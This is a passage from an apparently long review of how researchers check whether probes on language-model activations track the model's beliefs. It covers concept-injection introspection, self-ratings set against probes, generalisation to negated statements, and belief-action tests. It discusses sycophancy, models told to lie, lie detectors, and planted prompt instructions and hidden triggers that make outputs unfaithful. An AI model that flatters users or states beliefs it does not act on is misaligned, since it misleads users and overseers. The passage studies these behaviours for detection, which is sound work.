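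Using these reports as labels to choose a detector of injections can favor a useless detector over a perfect one. Suppose there are 100 injected trials and 100 ordinary ones, and the model reports an injection in only 20, all of them injected. A perfect detector agrees with the model on those 20 trials and the 100 ordinary ones, or 60% of the total. A detector that always outputs "no injection" agrees on 180 trials, or 90%.

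The setting is also artificial, as Lindsey acknowledges. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two of the answers suggested the model was aware of the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of usable responses and Llama in 32%, but they named the right concept in at most 14% and 13%, respectively. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Three out of four of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the content, one would expect its wrong answers to be related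 to the injected concept, such as "river" or "boat" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then mostly guess what it is.

Lederman and Mahowald's other controls weaken even the evidence that Qwen detects injections. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect at those layers. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

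Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model that can detect only the second will appear to detect the first. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. This weakens the case for using such reports to validate a belief probe, which requires the model to identify what it is representing and not just detect that something is unusual.

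Lederman and Mahowald also found signs that the reports understate what the activations contain. In trials where the models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials, and late layers then suppressed the difference. Training can help models report more. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that detection is strongest when a model speaks as its trained assistant persona, and Lindsey's base models, which had not been trained as assistants, did no better than chance. They cite Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts they had not met in training, with no false alarms.

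So a low success rate isn't a fixed limit on self-report. But once researchers train a model to report injected states, its reports become another instrument fitted to labels. Using them to identify states that arise naturally assumes they are equally accurate about those states, which is premise 3 applied to the reports.

### Ratings compared with probes

Perez and Long propose checking a model's self-reports against internal measures. The proposal is attractive for questions about welfare because nobody can look up whether a model is content, as they could a country's capital.

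*Don't Ask*, by Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi, partly takes up the proposal. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had each model answer the same neutral questions ("What is photosynthesis, in simple terms?") under two system prompts, one telling it to be happy and the other telling it to be sad. The difference between the average activations under the two prompts, scaled so that a few very variable entries would not dominate, gave the probe's direction. They tested the probe on short texts such as "I feel light and excited about today." They never fitted it to the models' self-ratings.

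They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight models, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. After each turn they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. Because the most likely digit hardly varied, they used the average of all ten digits weighted by their probabilities,

r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9).

For example, one model answered 5, but the weighted rating was 5.29.

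An earlier version of the study, mostly on one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, had given encouraging results. The rank correlation between the rating and the probe's score on the preceding reply ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest (1 would mean identical rankings of the conversations). Adding the probe's direction to the activations also shifted the ratings as expected. Going from the most negative to the most positive amount added raised them by 1.5 to 3.2 points for wellbeing, interest and focus, and by less for impulsivity.

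The October 2026 version, with more models and more controls, is much less encouraging. Probe scores taken before the question correlated only weakly with the ratings. The correlations were much stronger where the model began its answer, but even there they averaged 0.44 for wellbeing, 0.39 for interest, 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity. The question had changed the model's state. The spread of probe scores across conversations typically shrank to a fifth of what it was when the conversation simply continued, so asking the model how it feels may remove much of the difference in scores between a happy conversation and a gloomy one.

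The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. Happiness ratings were related as strongly to the probes for other states as to the wellbeing probe, and they changed little when the model was asked how happy the *user* seemed. The model may be rating the general mood of the conversation. Steering doesn't rule this out, because it shows that a direction can influence a rating, but not that the rating is about the model's own happiness. Larger models did no better on specificity or on the relation between ratings and probe readings taken before the question.

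A team that chose its wellbeing probe by how well it agreed with these ratings might end up with a probe for the mood of the conversation, or for the state that the rating question produces. *Don't Ask* avoids this by building the probes first. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for confidence barely changed the answers, so the problem seems to be worse for feelings than for confidence.

### Judging reports about sentience

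Researchers have also used indicators validated on facts to judge what models say about themselves. *Don't Ask* cites a study by Kaiser and Enderby, who asked whether models that deny being sentient believe their denials. They put about 50 questions on consciousness and experience to open models from three families, mostly small by current standards. Each question came in versions about humans, about language models in general and about the model itself. They compared the model's probability of answering "yes" with the output of three classifiers, trained on activations recorded under an ordinary prompt, an instruction always to answer "yes" and an instruction always to answer "no". They included the instructions so that the classifiers would learn to separate what a model takes to be true from what it says.

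The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for questions about humans and 0.12 for questions about itself. The classifier that Kaiser and Enderby trusted most, a logistic regression like the probe in the dam example, gave 0.98 and 0.07. When the model was ordered to say "yes", its own probability rose to nearly 1, but this classifier's score stayed below 0.25. Another classifier's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, which Kaiser and Enderby counted against it. That classifier was also less accurate on held-out questions from the training data. In a further test, the model denied knowing about subjects such as fraud and hacking that it very probably did know about, and the logistic classifier scored the denied claims as true. Kaiser and Enderby found no clear evidence that the denials of sentience were untruthful.

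These are good checks, and they rule out a classifier that merely copies the model's output. But the classifier could still be tracking what a well-informed observer would say. Such a classifier would ignore an order to say "yes" and contradict a false denial of knowledge about hacking. It would also score the model's sentience low, whatever the model believed. Treating the low score as evidence of sincerity therefore depends on premise 3, the assumption that because the classifier seemed to track belief on questions with accepted answers, it also does so on questions about the model's own experience.

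The report and the classifier can also agree when the model has misread the question, as happened with some questions about the senses. When Kaiser and Enderby asked Qwen whether "you can hear rhythm in music or speech", it answered "yes" and the classifier gave 1.00, but the model's written reasoning showed that it had taken "you" to mean the user. Kaiser and Enderby point out that even a sincere denial of sentience could be false if the model has poor self-knowledge.

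### Is the checking circular?

Checking indicators and reports against each other is circular if one gets all its credibility from the other. A clock set by the station clock can't confirm that the station clock is right. But if the two clocks were set by different time signals, their agreement is some evidence that both are right.

Agreement between a self-report and a probe is stronger evidence the less often they are wrong together. Suppose each is right 90% of the time about whether a model holds a belief, and the prior probability that it does is 50%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. If the probe always matches the report, agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 90%. If the probe is wrong in half the cases where the report is wrong,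 both are right in 85% of cases and both are wrong in 5%, so the probability is 0.85/0.90, or about 94%.

In these three examples, the report and the probe agree 82%, 100% and 90% of the time. With the error rates fixed, the more often they agree, the less evidence each agreement provides. A team that reports very high agreement needs to explain why the probe and the model wouldn't make the same mistakes.

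The probe and the self-report can be wrong in the same way even if nobody fitted the probe to the reports. The names in the prompt can produce both the probe's reading and the report, as in the test with France and Rome, or the model may misread the question, as with hearing rhythm. It helps to fix the probe before collecting the reports, and to test whether something simpler, such as the input or the mood of the conversation, predicts both. Concept injection provides a stronger check because the experimenter knows what was added without asking the model or reading a probe, but it only covers states that the experimenter created. For beliefs about the world, comparing the model's stated probability with its later behavior can provide a separate check.

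Disagreement between independently built measures is also informative, but it doesn't settle which one is wrong. In *Don't Ask*, the weak relation between ratings and probe readings taken before the question might mean that models report their states badly or that the probes measure something else. The system prompt used to build the wellbeing probe specified that the sadness should "show mostly in phrasing and cadence", so the probe could be detecting a gloomy writing style. A model that wrote gloomily while rating its happiness 7 out of 9 wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

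## From checked cases to unchecked ones

Suppose the probe in the dam example has passed every check so far. The team built it before collecting any self-reports, the reports seem sincere, and the probe agrees with them on nearly all of the thousand questions. But the sentence saying engineers finished the dam in 1962 isn't one of those questions. To infer anything from the probe's output on that sentence, the team has to assume premise 3, that the probe relates to belief in the same way when the model writes a report as when it answers a quiz.

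### Properties that coincide on the test questions

If a probe is highly accurate on a set of statements, it tracks some property that separates the true statements in that set from the false ones. That property could be truth, but it could also be whether a statement is widely believed, whether it is both true and easy to verify online, or whether the model would readily say it.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | True and easily verified online | Ready to be said |
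|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is in Japan" | no | no | no | no |
| "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" (a popular myth) | no | yes | no | depends on the model |
| "The village station opened on 3 May 1887" (true, but recorded only in one online archive) | yes | no | yes | depends on the model |
| "Paris is in Japan", after an order to agree with everything | no | no | no | yes |

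Most statements in truth datasets resemble the ones about Paris without the order. A probe that tracks any of the four properties will classify them correctly, however many are tested. We can tell which property it tracks only by testing it on statements like the other three.

The model's beliefs would be another column. A capable model presumably believes that Paris is in France and not in Japan, so this column would match the others for those claims. For the goldfish and the station, someone would have to find out what this particular model believes, which the probe was meant to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that adding sentences containing "not" to a dataset is easier than removing the other properties that correlate with truth.

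So when the probe's output drops at "1962", the model may believe that engineers finished the dam in another year. The output could also drop because few sources give the date, or because the model was about to write a different date.

### Cases that get checked because the model can report on them

A probe can be checked against self-reports only in cases the model can report on. The model has to understand the question, have an answer it can put into words, and give that answer consistently. These cases are therefore a biased sample, like the people reached by a phone survey about phone ownership. The activations in these cases may have features that a probe can use but that are missing when the model is, for example, halfway through writing a paragraph about a dam.

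Suppose researchers want to use a probe to read 1,000 of a model's states, and the model can report on 600 of them. If the probe is right about 95% of those 600 and 50% of the other 400, the team will measure 95% accuracy on the states it can check, although the average over all 1,000 is 77%. The team will then use the probe on the other 400, where its accuracy is only 50%.

Researchers often narrow the sample further. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, dropped the questions that the model's ordinary persona got wrong. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes cases where a probe would be especially useful.

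Asking a model a question can also change the activations that a probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted one set of probes to activations from bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another to the same statements with a request to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts about cities, the two sets had nearly perpendicular directions. Probes fitted to bare statements also did much worse at some layers when the prompt contained the request. Requests with different wording gave similar directions, so the difference seems to come from being asked at all. The dam probe has to transfer the other way, from questions to text that nobody asked about, and there is no obvious reason to expect that to be easier.

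### Why more checked cases don't help

Two hypotheses about the dam probe fit the checked cases equally well. The tracking hypothesis is that the probe gives a positive reading in 90% of cases where the model has the relevant belief and 10% of cases where it doesn't, whether or not anyone has checked them. The coincidence hypothesis is that the probe behaves this way in checked cases, but that in unchecked cases its readings are unrelated to belief and are positive half the time.

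Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds, and that in a given unchecked case there is also a 50% chance that the model has the belief. Then

P(positive reading, if the model has the belief) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

P(positive reading, if it does not) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

A positive reading therefore makes the belief 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 70% likely. In a checked case, the same reading would have made it 90% likely.

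Checking another hundred thousand questions would leave the figure at 70%, because both hypotheses predict the same results on them. More checked cases are evidence against the probe being unreliable everywhere, but the first few hundred had already made that implausible. More unchecked readings wouldn't help either. If the model has the belief in half the cases, both hypotheses predict that about half the readings will be positive.

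The team needs a test on which the hypotheses disagree. Suppose the probe would pass some separate test 80% of the time if it tracks belief and 20% of the time if the agreement was a coincidence. Passing raises the probability of tracking from 50% to 80%, and a positive reading in an unchecked case now makes the belief

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

or 82% likely. Failing the test would have lowered it to 58%. If the probe also passed a second, independent test of the same quality, the figure would rise to about 88%. It can never exceed 90%, since that is how reliable the probe is under the tracking hypothesis.

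The properties in the table are ordinary, and each would match belief on most quiz questions but could differ from it elsewhere. A property that matches belief on a thousand varied questions and is unrelated to it elsewhere is therefore less contrived than it sounds, and even odds may not be too generous to coincidence. Researchers have measured how often probes that do well on one set of cases fail on another, which is a better basis for the starting odds than how contrived a hypothesis sounds.

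### Negated statements

The best-known early failure involved the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell, using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and statements about subjects such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts. They trained the probe on all but one subject and tested it on the one left out. When that subject was scientific facts, the probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

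They then tested it on negated versions of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%. Training new probes on all the original statements, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy only to 53–60%. The training data for these probes included "The earth orbits the sun", labelled as true.

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have been wrong wherever it had previously been right, and scored about 18%. The original probes scored between the two. They may have partly tracked whether the things a sentence mentions belong together, as the earth and orbiting the sun do, which matches truth only when the sentence has no "not".

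Poulis and colleagues found a more extreme version in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From the fourth of the model's 32 layers onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. Probes trained on the same statements in the middle layers handled negation well.

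To explain the change, they compared two directions in the activations. True and false swap places along the first when a sentence contains "not", but not along the second. At layer 7, the direction that swaps accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. They were about equal by layer 12, and the stable direction accounted for more in later layers. The model seems to process what the sentence is about before it takes account of "not", so a probe trained on an early layer would detect an unfinished result.

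A reversed probe is worse than an unrelated one. Suppose that in unchecked cases the probe either tracks the belief or is reversed, reading positive 10% of the time when the model has the belief and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If these two possibilities are equally likely, a positive reading leaves the probability that the model has the belief at its starting value of 50%. Yet the early-layer probes had been almost perfect on the statements used to check them.

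### Success in more capable models

Truth probes can fail on negated statements in one model and succeed in another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure is mainly due to the model and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The choice of probe also mattered little in the more capable models.

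However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that scored 0.55 would pass, though few people would want to rely on it. Capability also may not explain the whole pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B they read activations from around the twelfth layer, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, and a later layer might have done better.

The rest of their evidence is more impressive. They randomised the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the same probes on its activations. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes were not creating the distinction themselves. Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to sentences joined by "and" or "or", trivia questions, and exam questions from many subjects, where they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on exam questions. Adding wrong answers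 to the examples in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the probes were responding to the final answer rather than the general reliability of the text.

Bao and colleagues also used a probe trained on short statements about animals and cities to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, with useful results. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. It accepted 80% of the answers, which implies that it removed roughly a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

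This is evidence against a crude form of the coincidence hypothesis, on which the probe stops working as soon as the format or subject changes. It is weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth rather than what people generally accept, since the answers to exam and trivia questions are usually both. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Because language models learn largely by imitating human text, they say, the probes probably capture an overlap between truth and what people accept. They also tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so we can only guess whether the trend continues in today's strongest models.

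### From one task to another

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, are much more pessimistic. They trained linear probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and mathematical word problems. Probes transferred well between similar sets of trivia questions but usually not to mathematics or biology.

They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most pairs scored below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, not 90, so "orthogonal" is a strong word for this. Even probes trained on six of the tasks together did clearly worse on the seventh than probes trained on that task, and no weighted combination of the six separate probes made up the difference.

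These probes were trained to predict whether the model's own answer to a question was correct, not whether the model believed it. If the model sincerely but wrongly believes that engineers finished the dam in 1962, a belief probe should give a positive reading, but the label here would be "incorrect". A model might get a trivia question wrong because it misremembers a name and a word problem wrong because it makes an arithmetic error, so it isn't surprising that a probe trained on one kind of mistake doesn't detect the other. The probes' failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence about belief than the paper's title suggests.

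Poulis and colleagues labelled statements by whether they were true, but their probes still often failed on more complex statements. Probes trained on facts about cities failed when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained at least some information about truth that the first probe missed. Probes also transferred poorly from sums with one operation to sums with two or three. On the hardest sums, even probes trained on the same kind of sum could do badly, perhaps because the model couldn't work out the answers. The researchers did not check what the model would have said, so we can't tell from their results whether the probes missed the model's beliefs or the model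 had no beliefs about those statements.

### Several truth directions at once

The favourable and unfavourable results may be compatible. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have some directions that track truth in many areas, some in several, and some in only one. A probe trained on one area can pick up a mixture of these directions. How well it transfers to other areas then depends on the mixture, which we can't infer from the probe's accuracy in the original area.

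The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others. Yet some pairs of probes had a cosine similarity near 0, including the probes for definitions and facts, even though the definitions probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts. Ordinary cosine similarity weights all entries of the activation equally, even those that hardly vary.

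They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary in the test data:

similarity(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation entry varies and how the entries vary together. For example, two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so their directions are almost opposite. If the first entry has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently, the weighted similarity is 99.91/100.09, or about 0.998. The probes give inputs nearly the same scores because the entry they weight differently barely changes.

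This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. That result weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument from perpendicular directions, but not their direct finding that accuracy fell on new tasks. The team can't use the measure to decide whether to trust the dam probe, because one of the two directions it compares comes from a probe trained on labeled target cases, and the team has no labels for those cases.

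### Flattery and pretence

The same probes almost completely failed on two other tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One tested for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an introduction from a supposedly expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer on 8.5% of the questions. The researchers counted these changed answers as lies and paired each with a case in which the user had agreed with the model from the start.

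Another possible explanation for the failure is that the model really changed its mind, in which case a belief probe should not have flagged the answer. A reasonable person leaning towards A might start to believe D if a Stanford physics professor says the answer is D. The model was more likely to give in when it had been less confident, as one would expect if it was sometimes persuaded. However, a probe trained on these examples could separate the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, so the activations retained some trace of the difference. It is harder to say whether this was a trace of a belief the model still held.

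In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers then read probes on true and false statements written into its reply. They counted the *true* statements as lies because the user expected falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore rank nearly every statement the wrong way round and have an AUROC close to 0, while one that tracked whether the model was complying would score close to 1. The probes trained on plain truths scored about 0.55, so they did neither consistently. That is worrying for anyone who wants to read them in an unusual context, even someone who wouldn't call the true statements lies.

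A probe trained on all the areas together, including these two, performed well on all of them. So the earlier failures were not due to the lack of a single direction that works in every area. But such a direction may only combine several narrow indicators. Suppose that true and false factual statements differ only in the first entry of an activation, and honest and flattering answers differ only in the second. A probe that adds the two entries will work on both, even if the two differences are unrelated. It will not detect a kind of falsehood that shows up only in a third entry.

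Adding sycophancy to the training data also made it a checked kind of case instead of an unchecked one. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that their probes did almost as well as specialised ones when the training mixture included every task, but not when it left out the task they were tested on. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that coverage "is never guaranteed".

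Training the model further can also stop a probe from working. In a related comparison, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 after it. A team that validated its probe on one version of a model would have to validate it again on the next.

### Reading the context when the output departs from it

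Some indicators stay accurate when the model's output is wrong. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) introduced the probes that Chalmers uses as an example of decoding whole propositions. When a passage says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes match each name to a job using a part of the activation space where "Greg" and "nurse" have similar vectors but "Greg" and "physicist" do not.

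*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* describes probes that were trained on simple template sentences but still worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish. More importantly, the propositions they decoded still matched the context in three settings where the models' answers did not. The answers failed to match because of instructions planted in the prompt, hidden triggers that set off behaviour learned in training, or gender bias.

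This is a stronger test than more quiz questions because it distinguishes between two of the rival explanations. A probe that tracked what the model was ready to say would have matched the unfaithful answers. The result also suggests that a model can keep track of what it has read while saying something else, which is the kind of case people want belief probes for.

But the probes may track what the context says whether or not the model believes it, as with the novel about the cheese moon. A test of belief would need contexts that the model has good reason to reject. The probes also work with a fixed list of properties, so they could not give the dam's actual completion date unless someone put dates on the list.

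### When the step is justified

The simplest way to support premise 3 is to **sample the checked cases the same way as the unchecked ones**. The dam team could pick sentences at random from reports the model writes in ordinary use and find out what the model believes about each one. If the probe is right on 180 of 200 sentences, its accuracy on sentences of this kind is about 90%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. This estimate follows from ordinary statistics and requires no theory of what the probe tracks. It applies only to the kind of sentences the team sampled, and it stops applying if the reports change or someone retrains the model.

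The hard part is finding out what the model believes about the 200 sentences. The team could ask a separate copy of the model a neutral question about each one, but again, asking may change the state. If the team is using the probe because it distrusts the model's reports in these cases, it can't check the probe against those reports.

Some sampled sentences may also concern things about which the model has no belief. A probe whose only classes are true and false will still score them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes and combine it with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled cases to set a limit on errors. The usual guarantee depends on the new cases resembling the labelled ones. Azizian and colleagues tried conformal prediction on unfamiliar tasks, aiming to accept no more than 30%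 of wrong answers. The standard version accepted 25% on average, but 47% or more in a fifth of the tests. A version designed for new tasks lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

When representative checks are unavailable, the team can test cases where belief differs from the other properties the probe might be detecting. These could include popular myths that the model rejects, obscure facts it demonstrably relies on, and statements it makes only when instructed to. The team needs evidence of belief in these cases that doesn't come from the probe, such as how the model acts on the information. A test is useful if a rival explanation would probably fail it. Another hundred statements about unfamiliar cities would add very little evidence, because a probe for widely believed claims would pass as easily as a probe for belief. If propositional probes stay faithful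 even when the model's output doesn't, that is good evidence that they aren't just detecting what the model is ready to say, but almost no evidence that they aren't just detecting what the context states.

No set of tests can rule out every rival explanation, so the team would also like to show a **shared mechanism**, meaning that the model uses the same internal state in the same way when it answers quizzes and when it writes reports. People trust a mercury thermometer in a lake where nobody has used one because they know mercury expands with heat there too. Interventions on activations can provide comparable evidence for a probe.

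The evidence so far suggests that models may not use the broadest truth directions to decide what to write. Ying and colleagues added various directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it considered correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. On average, directions that detected truth in only one area increased the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by about 5%, while the direction that detected truth in all areas reduced them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. But a team that chose its probe for wide coverage could end up with one that detects truth in every area tested without measuring anything the model uses to decide what to write.

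## Actions and interventions as independent checks

The team can test its dam probe without asking the model about the date. For example, it could have the model plan a major inspection for 50 years after the dam's completion. If the model wrote "1962" in its report but plans the inspection for 2010, it is acting as though the dam was completed in 1960, which supports the probe's low output at "1962". The team could also alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the planned date changes.

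### When a choice gives away more than the stated probability

A model's choices can also show that the probability it states isn't the belief it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that needs no access to activations.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them turn out to have it. In separate conversations, the model sees the same records and recommends a scan for 100 of the patients. If the records affect its choices only through that 30%, there should be about 30 cases among the patients it recommends scanning and about 30 among the rest. If there are instead 45 and 15, something in the records led the model to pick out the sicker patients, and its stated probability did not reflect that information.

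In symbols, the condition is

a ⊥ θ | P, which means Pr(θ = 1 | a, P) = Pr(θ = 1 | P).

Here a is the model's action, θ is the true outcome (1 if the patient has the disease) and P is the stated probability. Once we know P, a should give no further information about θ. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.30, but the left-hand side is 0.45 for the patients the model would scan and 0.15 for the others.

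The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. The model would pass if half the patients in each group had the disease, although 30% would be a poor estimate. Researchers also don't need to know how much weight the model gives to missing a case, because that affects how many patients it scans, but not which patients it picks among those it gave a 30% probability. The choices can also be partly random.

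Yamin and colleagues tried four models from 2025 on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure how much the stated probabilities left out, they predicted each patient's outcome from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In several combinations it made no measurable difference. The stated probability was therefore a good but incomplete summary of what guided the stronger models' choices.

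Failing the test doesn't prove that the model misreported its belief. Suppose it honestly reports a 30% risk of disease for every patient but prefers to scan older people for reasons unrelated to risk. If the older patients happen to be sicker, its choices will predict the disease and it will fail the test. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome. Some assumption like this is necessary. If preferences could depend on anything in the record, any choices would be compatible with any belief.

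Variation between conversations could also cause a failure. The model states its probability in one conversation and chooses in another. If it overlooks different things in each, the choice adds information beyond the stated probability, even though both are sincere.

A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would satisfy the first condition, so Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices shift consistently towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this second condition, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly violated it. A model could meet both conditions and still be lying if it is sophisticated enough to act as though its false reports were true.

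### One belief behind many choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for one number that would explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to identify hidden enemies) and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

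Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent. One prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that paid 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability is p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. A model with a single belief about the patient, and no aversion to risk, should give the same answer to both.

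Smolin and Wilder call the number z and assume that, for each decision prompt,

ln[Pr(yes)/Pr(no)] = α + β · ln[z/(1 − z)].

They fit α and β to the model's answers and require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α = 2.77 and β = 2, the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" at z = 0.2, and says "yes" 88% of the time at z = 0.4.

They then estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable and more sensitive to wording, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. Using two numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave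 over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

On the interpretive account, this is good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief, at least about questions like these. It also gives some reason to rely on stated probabilities. But the decisions are less independent of self-reports than they seem, because the prompts told the model to give its reasoning first, so it could have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. The results also don't show that any activation holds z, since the model could work out the risk from the patient's record each time. Smolin and Wilder present their approach as a counterpart to work on activations, because it specifies the behaviour that such work should explain.

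They also found that a model's belief can change as it reasons. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. The dam team should therefore get the inspection plan from the same conversation as the report if it can, because the model might settle on a different date in a fresh conversation.

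### Walking into a wall

In three decisions from the grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked. The researchers offer these cases only as illustrations, so they are little evidence of how often this happens. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 161 instances it switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those, all six of its reports about its current situation, such as where the walls were, remained correct.

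If a model reports a wall to its left and then moves left, the report may not reflect what the model believed when it moved. Asking about the wall draws attention to that cell, and the model may work out the answer only then. In 15 matched situations, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were always right. Probes on activations recorded before its original reasoning began were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. So the model may sometimes have lacked the information when it chose its move, although the probes could also have missed it.

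Alternatively, the model may have represented the wall without using that information, for instance because it was just heading towards the key. Or it may have used the information when weighing its options, but something else, plausibly the text of its reasoning, controlled the final choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to that move. It did so 62.5% of the time even when it had given a probability of at least 95% to the move it would otherwise have made. A mistaken sentence in the model's own reasoning might similarly override its correct representation of the wall.

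All three explanations assume that the model wants to avoid wasting a move. Okcu and colleagues tried to infer what it values from the moves it made, and then defined a belief-action gap:

R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move).

They calculate both expected values from a probe's probabilities for the model's situation. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. If moving up is worth 5 from the first cell and 0 from the second, its expected value is 4. If moving right is worth 1 from the first cell and 6 from the second, its expected value is 2. If the model moves right, the gap is 4 − 2 = 2.

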